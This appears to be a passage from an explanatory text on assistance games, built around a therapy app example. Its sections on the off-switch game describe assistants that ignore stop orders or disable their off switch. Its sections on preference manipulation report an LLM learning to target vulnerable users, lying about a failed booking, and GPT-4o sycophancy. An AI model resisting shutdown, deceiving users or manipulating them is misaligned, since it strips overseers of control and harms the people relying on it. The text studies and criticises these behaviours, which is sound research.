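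### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

Dragan doubts that people solve games like this in everyday tasks, and many patients will start with a stretch for no particular reason. The table shows how often the patient in the example gets the session they wanted, assuming neither side makes random errors.

| | Patient teaches | Patient acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| App expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
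| App doesn't expect teaching | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four combinations rank in this order, allowing for ties, in every game with a shared reward. Each app responds as well as possible to the kind of patient it expects, and with an app that doesn't expect teaching, a patient who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't. An app that overlooks teaching therefore never does worse than one that sees teaching where there is none.

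Milli and Dragan then reanalysed an experiment in which sixty people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. The experimenters told one group that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. A simulated robot that expected teaching was slightly worse at inferring the dangerous colours from this group's routes than one that didn't, though the difference wasn't significant. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. That explains part of the result, but when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the robot that expected teaching still did better, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

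Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that expecting teaching makes a robot more responsive to the person, even if its model of the person is wrong. The example supports this, since only an app that expects teaching can ever give the patient two stretches. But the extra control is useful only to patients who know that starting with a stretch will get them another one. The app could tell them this, which fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion of building robots that are easier to teach.

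### Why an unsure assistant would let itself be stopped

A person can also teach an assistant by stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with three options. It can act at once, propose the action and let the person stop it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If U is the worth of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it, the robot's incentive to propose and wait is

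Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, so Δ can't be negative. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, Δ is positive. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is above or below zero.

Suppose the app is about to start a full session, which is worth 10 to the patient if the shoulder can tolerate it and −20 if it can't. The table shows the app's incentive to let the patient stop the session, for three levels of belief that the session would be harmful.

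| Probability of harm | Patient always decides correctly | Patient is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.81 |

The app's incentive to wait for the patient's decision weakens as the app becomes more certain about what to do. If the patient sometimes errs, the incentive turns negative when the probability of harm falls below about 5%, and the app then calculates that it does better by ignoring the patient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the person's decision were unrelated to U, as when lightning cuts the power, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

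*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for several models of imperfect people, proving that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, as the bottom row of the table shows. Designers also can't solve the problem by making an assistant as unsure as possible, because it would then be no good at choosing what to propose.

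The more serious objection is that the calculation uses the assistant's own beliefs, which may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an assistant whose reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of the cases with an error, the assistant ignores an order to stop and causes a loss of 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 per game, and the most anyone can win is 2. A hard-coded rule to obey the order brings the expected reward to 0.9, which makes the game worth playing, unless the assistant can find a way to avoid situations where it could receive the order.

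A therapy app should have a hard-coded stop button for the same reason. In the bottom row of the table, always obeying a patient who errs 10% of the time loses 0.81 per session if the app is right that the probability of harm is 1%, but gains 2.8 if the true probability is 20%.

The argument also assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this is false. The user knows which version of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version its file-deletion code is meant for. If the assistant always asks permission, the outcome is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking, since a mismatch does little damage, and asks only about code for the new version, which could crash the computer.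 The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often. In therapy, the patient feels the shoulder and the app may hold the physiotherapist's notes, so each has information the other lacks. The app could show the patient the notes before asking. Garber and colleagues prove that if the app can pass on everything it has observed, it is optimal to leave the decision to a rational patient.

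### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Earlier researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. The person sees the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. They gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change.

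A standard learning algorithm, PPO, built almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to leave them alone. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
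- a set of promising actions for the assistant;
- an estimate of the reward still to come.

A tree search then tries sequences of assistant actions. It draws the person's replies from the network's predictions and scores each block by its average reward across the possible houses. The network learns from the results to choose better actions. In simulation, the trained network did about as well without the search as with it, so the search seems to matter mainly during training.

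Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person and trained the assistant to respond to it, rather than solving for both sides of the game. This turns the game back into a POMDP. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did the same in REVOIR, their method for deciding when to ask. The choice of human model matters a great deal. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, real players working alone finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward finished at least 99%, and the best of those trained only to imitate people finished about 41%. Laidlaw and colleagues used a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75%.

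With this simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved four actions.

Sixteen people then each built a house several times, alone and with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked that it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong for the same reason.

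This is good evidence that the approach can work with real people on a task with a huge number of goals. It is weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the usual training of chatbots, because the comparison assistant went through only the imitation stage of that training. The researchers left out the later stage, which uses human ratings, because it didn't fit the building game easily.

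### Learning to understand each other

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible teamwork. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a simpler game with many rounds. In each round, the person sees what they currently want and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, then both receive the reward.

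Even this is hard to plan, because the number of possible pairs of policies is enormous. With ten possible wants and five actions for each side, there are about 30 billion. The researchers compare what the two sides earn with what the best fixed pair would have earned over the same T rounds:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × best possible total − actual total

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, so the guarantee approaches about 63% of the best total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists think have none.

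Regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

The person also has to follow an algorithm, which works out a good pair of policies from what the person has wanted so far and rarely changes them, so that the assistant has time to catch up. No patient will do this. The assistant also needs to see the reward after every round, and a therapy app has no measurement of it. Ninety days would also be far too short. Even with two actions for each side, and taking the unstated constant in the bound as 1, the bound allows regret of about seven times the most reward the two could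 get in that time.

### Do people know their own reward?

All these results assume that the person knows what they want. The Minecraft players did because the game showed them a see-through outline of the finished house, but a patient has nothing similar to show them what a recovered shoulder would be like.

The assumption fits pain best, since patients know better than anyone how much they hurt now. But pain changes, and θ is fixed in the original game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round, but neither side's actions can affect how it changes, whereas today's exercises can make tomorrow's pain better or worse. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that assistance games mainly represent uncertainty about a person's objectives, and argues that an assistant should also remain uncertain about the person's condition. For the therapy app, it makes sense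 to treat pain as a hidden state and use θ for how the patient weighs pain against recovery.

Because pain differs from injury, a patient who knows exactly how much the shoulder hurts can still misjudge what a session is worth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for part of this. In the game it describes, a customer turns to the assistant because she can't identify the better options herself. The assistant learns her tastes from her past choices and recommends something better. Her choices still have to reflect her tastes, at least imperfectly.

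Motivation fits the assumption worst. The hyperbolic patient from earlier valued Tuesday's session at 0.17 on Monday and at −0.5 on Tuesday. Both values were accurate about how the session seemed to the patient at the time, but the game allows only one reward function. If the designers use Monday's, the app will treat Tuesday's refusal as an error and, if it is confident enough, will have a reason to override it. If they use Tuesday's, the app will let the patient skip the session, which by Monday's reward function is a failure to help.

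## What happens when the true cause is missing from the model?

Suppose the designers of the therapy app left pain out of its model. The model includes only motivated patients, who skip a session with probability 0.2, and unmotivated ones, who skip with probability 0.8. Each skip therefore multiplies the odds of low motivation by four. Starting from 0.5, the probability of low motivation rises to 0.8 after one skip, 0.94 after two and about 0.98 after three. The patient is actually skipping because their shoulder hurts, but the app gave pain a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so it stays at zero. Even if the patient types "it hurts", the app can treat the message only as evidence about motivation.

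The app now encourages the patient more strongly. The patient gives in and does one session, which makes the shoulder worse, and then skips the next three. Those four days raise the app's estimated odds of low motivation from 64:1 to 1,024:1.

This app's model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the true explanation for the patient's behaviour. An app whose candidate explanations all fit the behaviour equally well can stay unsure, but this one becomes confident in a wrong explanation.

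### Why more data can make the error worse

Bayes' rule compares the candidates with one another but doesn't measure whether the best one fits the data well. A patient in pain who skips 60% of sessions matches neither candidate, and over 30 sessions would skip about 18 and attend about 12. Each attended session cancels one skip, which leaves six skips' worth of evidence and odds of 4,096 to 1 for low motivation.

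The usual measure of how badly a candidate fits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true skip rate q and a candidate's rate p, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For this patient, the divergence D is 0.10 for "unmotivated" and 0.38 for "motivated", so the log odds of "unmotivated" over "motivated" grow by an average of 0.28 per session. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, explains that a learner who has ruled out the truth becomes certain of whichever remaining candidate has the smallest divergence. If the patient in pain skipped only 40% of sessions, the app would become just as certain that they were motivated.

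The statistician Robert Berk proved the basic result in 1966 for data that the learner can't influence. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends it to learners that do influence their data, as an app does. The belief then settles near the candidates that best fit the data produced by the learner's own mix of actions.

When an app's model leaves out pain, its policy can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose a patient in pain skips 40% of sessions when left alone and 80% when pushed, and the app pushes only patients it classifies as unmotivated. If it leaves this patient alone, the record looks like a motivated patient's, so it keeps leaving them alone. If a few bad days lead it to push, the skip rate rises to 80%, which is what its model predicts for an unmotivated patient, so it keeps pushing.

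*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain bad habits in language models, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. If a model can't distinguish approval from accuracy, the responses to its flattery may keep confirming its picture of what users want. The theory also predicts cycles, in which a model alternates between two policies because each produces evidence for the other. The paper reports that experiments on six families of language models matched these predictions. The models in those experiments were responding to rewards, not diagnosing a person, so the results support the therapy example only by analogy.

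One odd remedy is to update less on each observation than Bayes' rule would. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that if a learner's updates are small enough, its beliefs stay close to the mixture of candidates that best matches the truth most of the time. For the patient who skips 60% of sessions, that mixture is two thirds "unmotivated" and one third "motivated". The app would then predict attendance correctly and stay unsure whether the patient is motivated, but its model would still leave out pain. It would also learn more slowly about every patient its model does fit.

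### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

A model can include every motive and still be wrong about how people act on them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which of these errors still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer a good enough reward function. Under the paper's stricter test, the inferred reward function must rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

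The Boltzmann-rational model passes this test with any wrong value of the rationality parameter β. Suppose exercising is worth 1 more than skipping to a patient whose β is 2, so that they attend 88% of sessions. An app that assumes β = 1 will infer that exercising is worth 2 more. It will also double all the patient's other rewards, so the order of the policies doesn't change. But because the app gets the sizes of the rewards wrong, it would predict 95% attendance with a badge worth 1 per session, when the true figure is 98%.

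Under the strict test, the model tolerates only that error. Skalse and Abate show that it tolerates much more if the observer needs only the best policy, as long as the best action is always the most likely one. For example, the patient could choose carefully in the morning and carelessly at night. A model that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error.

A wrong discount factor is far more dangerous. Suppose a patient with a discount factor of 0.8 attends 73% of sessions, but the app uses 0.9. One reward function that fits values the session at −17 today and its benefit at 20 tomorrow, since −17 + 0.9 × 20 = 1. Later the designers measure the patient's discount factor and change the app's value to 0.8. With the same rewards, attending is now worth 1 less than skipping, so the app predicts 27% attendance.

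Making the error smaller doesn't remove the problem. If the app assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the truth is 0.89, rewards of −179 and 200 produce the same reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, where they rank policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that, as long as actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities, such as how likely a session is to help.

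These are worst cases. One awkward pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, but few patients weigh a loss of 179 against a gain of 200. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they find conditions under which the error in the rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that one of those conditions is opaque and that no one has shown it usually holds. Still, Nofshin and colleagues' chainworld provides practical evidence that a slightly wrong model can help, since it did well under most small departures from its assumptions. They judged it by how well it helped, though, and helping well is easier than getting the rewards right.

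Larger errors also do harm in ordinary cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares how well an observer can draw inferences about several kinds of irrational people, with and without knowing how they are irrational. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more damage to the inference than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to the nearer of two rewards because they can't see the other. The observer concludes that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the farther one.

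Designers can exclude the awkward pairs by allowing only certain kinds of reward function, but Skalse and Abate warn that the true reward function must be among those allowed. An app that allowed only rewards for "effort" and "recovery" might exclude pain again.

### Noticing that nothing fits

Because an error in β does so little harm, β can also be used to measure how well the model currently fits the person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this with a drone that shares a room with someone walking. The drone predicts that the person will head straight for a known goal. If they do, its estimate of β rises and its predictions narrow. If they swerve, the estimate falls, the predictions spread out, and the drone plans a route that allows for more of the paths the person might take. It gradually gives old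 observations less weight, so its confidence can recover.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In one setting, the walkers avoided a coffee spill missing from the drone's model. The drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner than drones with β fixed high or low. When the walkers headed for a goal missing from the model, it kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, it did no worse than the others. But because the drone was simulated, the walkers couldn't react to it, so the tests leave out the kind of feedback that traps the therapy app.

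Caution is also simpler for a drone than for the app. A drone can safely keep clear of a person whatever their reason for swerving, though its route will be longer. If the app's confidence falls, its predictions of attendance move towards 50%, but that doesn't show whether pushing the patient is dangerous. The app's designers have to choose a fallback in advance, such as gentle stretching, and accept that some unmotivated patients will get less encouragement than they need.

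*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to learning what people want. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and its model covers three things a person might care about: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The robot estimates β separately for each combination of these preferences. If every estimate is low, it can stop and ask.

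Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right preference. When they asked people to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the model didn't cover, the robot had low confidence in every preference. But from a different starting position, some people who kept the coffee away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop.

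When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it during a task, the robot compares that push with the smallest one that would have changed the features it knows about in the same way. Pushing the arm sideways is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so a sideways push suggests that the person wants something else. The robot learns less from a push the more inefficient it is.

Another 12 people tested this method against one that trusted every correction. When a correction concerned something missing from the model, such as holding the cup upright, this method led to significantly less error. When the model covered the correction, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with this method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach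 the robot what the person wanted.

For the therapy app, the method would work on some patients but fail on the one in the opening example. A patient who skips 60% of sessions fits "unmotivated" only if β falls to about 0.3 of its assumed value, and that drop is a sign that the true cause may be missing from the model. A patient who skips every session because of pain looks like a consistently unmotivated patient, so the app would become more confident in the wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis may explain a small amount of data well. The app would need more varied evidence, such as whether the patient still does leg exercises.

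### Leaving room for another cause

Designers could add an "other cause" hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.1 and split the rest equally between the two original hypotheses. Because nobody knows what the other cause is, this hypothesis would give each session a 50% chance of being skipped. After three skips, its probability falls to about 0.05 because "unmotivated" predicted them better. After a month of 30 sessions with 18 skips, it rises to about 0.74 because the original hypotheses both fit the patient badly.

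Replacing "other cause" with pain works much better. Suppose pain, like low motivation, predicts skips with probability 0.8. After three skips, the app gives pain a probability of about 0.18, and further skips don't change the odds of pain relative to low motivation. Encouragement is still the better choice, even with the payoffs for a serious injury. But a perfectly reliable answer from the patient is now worth about 5, whereas it was worth nothing in the original model because no answer could lead the app to infer pain. Including the right cause, even at a small probability, gives the app a reason to ask, though it will also question some patients who are only bored.

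No designer can name every cause, so some recent systems generate their own candidate causes. *AutoToM* (2025) starts without a fixed list of beliefs or goals and revises its model of the person when the results look poor. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to keep and update a set of possible goals in plain words, with a probability for each. In three kinds of task, it matched people's preferences better than methods that relied on the conversation alone, but it needed more calls to the language model. *MindZero* (2026) notes that an assistant has to make such inferences at every step, and that helping with a wrong guess and then changing course can have serious consequences.

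A longer list of possible causes is less likely to omit the true one, but it also raises the chance that some wrong cause will fit a short record. Bobu and colleagues found this weakness the most fundamental.

A language model may not choose "none of the above" even when it is the correct option. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos after removing the right answer. The models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as they had been when the right one was available, and they gave "none of the above" very little probability. Moving that option elsewhere in the list didn't solve the problem.

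### Checking predictions and calling a human

An app can also compare the patient's record with the predictions of the hypothesis it rates most likely. If it has concluded that the patient is unmotivated, it should predict about 24 skips in 30 sessions. The chance of an unmotivated patient skipping 18 or fewer is just under 1%, so 18 skips should make the designers doubt the model. Three skips in a row would give them no reason to doubt it, since an unmotivated patient would skip three in a row about half the time.

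The check also fails in the trap described earlier, where pushing a patient in pain produces exactly the 80% skip rate the app predicts. A better check is whether the help works. Suppose the designers think encouragement should cut an unmotivated patient's skip rate to 50%. Such a patient would skip eight or more of ten encouraged sessions only about 5% of the time. But this test means pushing a patient with a sore shoulder for ten sessions, and it would also raise a false alarm for about one in twenty unmotivated patients. Testing predictions about gentle exercises would be safer.

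When a check fails, the app can pass the case to the physiotherapist. Many systems instead pass on a case when the model's confidence is low, which can leave a person with most of the cases. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 written cases, each with a list of possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis in 52 cases. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that returned a probability for each option, was right in 63.5% of these. If it had kept only answers with a probability of at least 0.9, 95.5% of them would have been right, but a doctor would have had to handle 58% of the cases.

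The same threshold was less reliable for another model, Jev. Its confident answers were 98.5% correct on exam questions but only 84.6% on these cases, so a threshold that works for one task may not work for another.

In the other 18 cases, the right diagnosis was missing from the list, so any answer that passed the threshold would have been wrong. A hand-over rule based on confidence can't catch a wrong answer that has high confidence, and the therapy app's confidence was 98% after three skips.

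The app therefore needs at least one rule that doesn't depend on what it has inferred about the patient, such as telling the physiotherapist whenever a patient misses three sessions in a row. Among patients without pain, a motivated one would miss any given three sessions only 0.8% of the time and an unmotivated one 51% of the time, so the rule's main drawback would be unnecessary calls to unmotivated patients whose shoulders are fine.

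## When does helping become changing the person?

Suppose the therapy app earns more reward the happier the patient says they are with their shoulder. It could get the patient to exercise, which takes months and may not work. It could also persuade the patient that a stiff shoulder is nothing to worry about, which might take a week. If the app were rewarded for the patient's motivation instead, it could make them so attached to a streak that they exercise on an inflamed joint. Both the persuasion and the streak would increase the app's reward without improving the shoulder.

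This can happen because the app's actions alter the motivation it is trying to infer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits, so it does that and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

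### Whose preferences count?

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic reward MDP, which adds a set Θ of cognitive states to a standard MDP. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. An action a can change both the world state s and the person's cognitive state θ, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that they become s′ and θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can evaluate what happens while the person is in a different state. For example, a person can have views while sober about how a bartender should treat them when they are drunk.

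In one of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone, after which she is tired. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energised Diana values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for days when she would be tired. The table compares two plans over three days, starting with Diana tired, under four standards for whose preferences count.

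| Standard | Whose preferences count | Nudge every day | Leave her alone | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Diana as she was at the start | −300 | 30 | Leave alone |
| Current | Diana as she is each day | 100 | 30 | Nudge |
| Final | Diana as she ends up | 300 | 30 | Nudge |
| Counterfactual | Diana as she would be without the trainer | −300 | 30 | Leave alone |

If the nudges are welcome help, the initial and counterfactual standards forbid them. In a second case with the same numbers, Bob's AI can show him conspiracy theories, which he hates. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. Under the current and final standards, the AI should convert him. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happens to Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only their states, actions and rewards can get both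 right.

The initial and counterfactual standards can also approve harmful influence, even though they look safer. Derek wants to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would be unhappy as one. Under the initial standard, the assistant should keep him writing however miserable he gets. The same is true under the counterfactual standard, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, then under the initial standard it should pull him back toward conspiracy theories whenever he drifts away.

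Carroll and colleagues compare four more standards:

- Looking only one step ahead leaves Diana and Bob alone, but it favours clickbait, which people enjoy now and come to distrust.
- Forbidding any change in preferences relative to having no assistant also forbids Diana's nudges.
- Choosing one reward function as the correct one works only if the designer chooses well.
- The most cautious standard allows a plan only if every one of the person's reward functions rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Tired Diana doesn't, so the trainer does nothing.

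Nudging Diana earns a total reward of 100, against 30 for leaving her alone, but this supports the current standard only if a point means the same to tired Diana as to energised Diana. Adding up rewards also gives each version of a person a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob raised his objection to −1,000, the converted Bob could raise his enthusiasm to match, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

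Designers who treat motivation as part of the state, as in the therapy app's POMDP, still have to choose a standard. If the reward depends on how the patient feels about each session at the time, they have chosen the current standard, perhaps without noticing.

### A robot that makes people more helpful

Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, built a robot that plans to change how willing a person is to help others, which is a hidden state. In an online game, the person and the robot collect separate sets of tokens, and each sometimes gets trapped in a room that only the other can unlock. When the person is trapped, the robot decides whether to help. When the robot is trapped, it decides whether to flash its room as a signal, then sees whether the person comes.

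The researchers recorded 540 people playing five rounds each. Some played with a robot that helped and some with one that didn't. Within each group, the robot either signalled or stayed silent. The odds that a person would help were about ten times as high if the robot helped. Signalling had no statistically significant effect.

The researchers couldn't record a person's true willingness to help, so they fitted a POMDP with expectation-maximisation. This method starts with guesses about how the robot's actions change the hidden state and how often people in each state help. It estimates which state each person was probably in, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. A model with four states fitted best, and the researchers labelled them from "non-prosocial" to "high-prosocial".

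The robot's reward depends directly on the person's state. With the test's settings, the robot gets about 41 more reward at each interaction when the person is in the highest state than in the lowest, and helping reduces its reward by 15. The robot therefore gains by making the person more helpful, whether or not the person wants that.

In a second experiment, 100 new people played nine rounds with a robot. Twenty played with a robot using the learned policy, and 20 with each of four simpler policies. Teams with the learned policy collected about 13 more tokens per round than teams whose robot never helped or signalled, and the people in them helped 17 percentage points more often. But the learned policy did not do significantly better on either measure than a robot that always helped and signalled. Zahedi and colleagues say their policy needed less helping and signalling. The results are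 good evidence that people return help, but weaker evidence that inferring a hidden state works better than always helping. The researchers also acknowledge that they inferred people's motivations from behaviour and did not verify them.

Making people more helpful by helping them seems fairly benign, but other robots influence people in less friendly ways. A car might push into a lane so that other drivers yield, for example. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues define influence as a change in the person's behaviour that raises the robot's own reward. They tested 11 people with a drone and 20 in a driving simulator. Existing methods worked for the first few interactions, but then people learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A method that modelled how people adapt maintained its influence better over more than 25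 interactions.

In a therapy app, a patient who stopped responding to badges would be harder to help, but also harder to push in the wrong direction.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Zahedi and colleagues deliberately rewarded their robot for changing people, but a language model can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what users liked.

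In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

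Here the model, rewarded for user approval, inferred a hidden trait and planned around it. Nobody told it to look for vulnerable people. Their descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to spot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that hint.

The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a travel-booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The reasoning that models wrote before replying almost always justified harmful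 advice as good for the user.

The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this would happen with real users.

### What happened with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The model began validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

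In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery that users come to regret. But Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can also make influencing people more worthwhile. Over two days, the current standard favors leaving Diana and Bob alone, by 20 to 0. On the third day, the reward from the changed person outweighs the initial objection. Similarly, a user who has come to depend on flattery may report high satisfaction for years.

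*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The researchers rated each conversation on how much it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but severe cases were more frequent in personal areas such as relationships and health. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

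In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's long-term interests, but also note that many people may simply want to defer to someone. The ratings don't show which explanation is right.

However, people don't always favor flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) examined three collections of human preferences between chatbot replies. On average, people slightly preferred more validating replies, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Feedback also may not be the only source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether models already flatter users before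 training on feedback.

An assistant that responds to feelings may need to be especially careful. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models agree with users more when the users express emotion. It warns that people who feel understood tend to keep talking, disclose more and gradually defer to the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around people's well-being, adds that models rewarded for affirmation learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. The therapy app could tell a discouraged patient that their frustration makes sense without agreeing that the exercises are pointless.

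### Should an app work on motivation at all?

The best argument for letting the app influence a patient's motivation is that the patient asked for it. They want a working shoulder, know they tend to skip exercises, and installed the app for that reason. Someone who asks a friend to drag them to the gym doesn't usually feel manipulated when the friend turns up. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, by asking for help, the patient rather than the designer chooses which reward function should count.

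Even an assistant that doesn't try to change what a person wants can still influence it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that tools, and even the questions others ask, partly shape people's preferences. For instance, people like a treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by the matching death rate. An app that asks "How bad is the pain today?" may already affect how much the patient wants to exercise. Kanwal and Tran also point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences openly, and that many people consider this legitimate for habits such as smoking.

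A patient who installs an app gives only weak consent to being changed by it. They may have agreed to reminders without imagining that the app would learn which fears motivate them to exercise. Sharma and colleagues go further and argue that an assistant risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even when it is meant to help. Patients may also come to depend on the app and stop exercising when their subscription ends, and a company that earns money from subscriptions has little reason to prevent this dependence.

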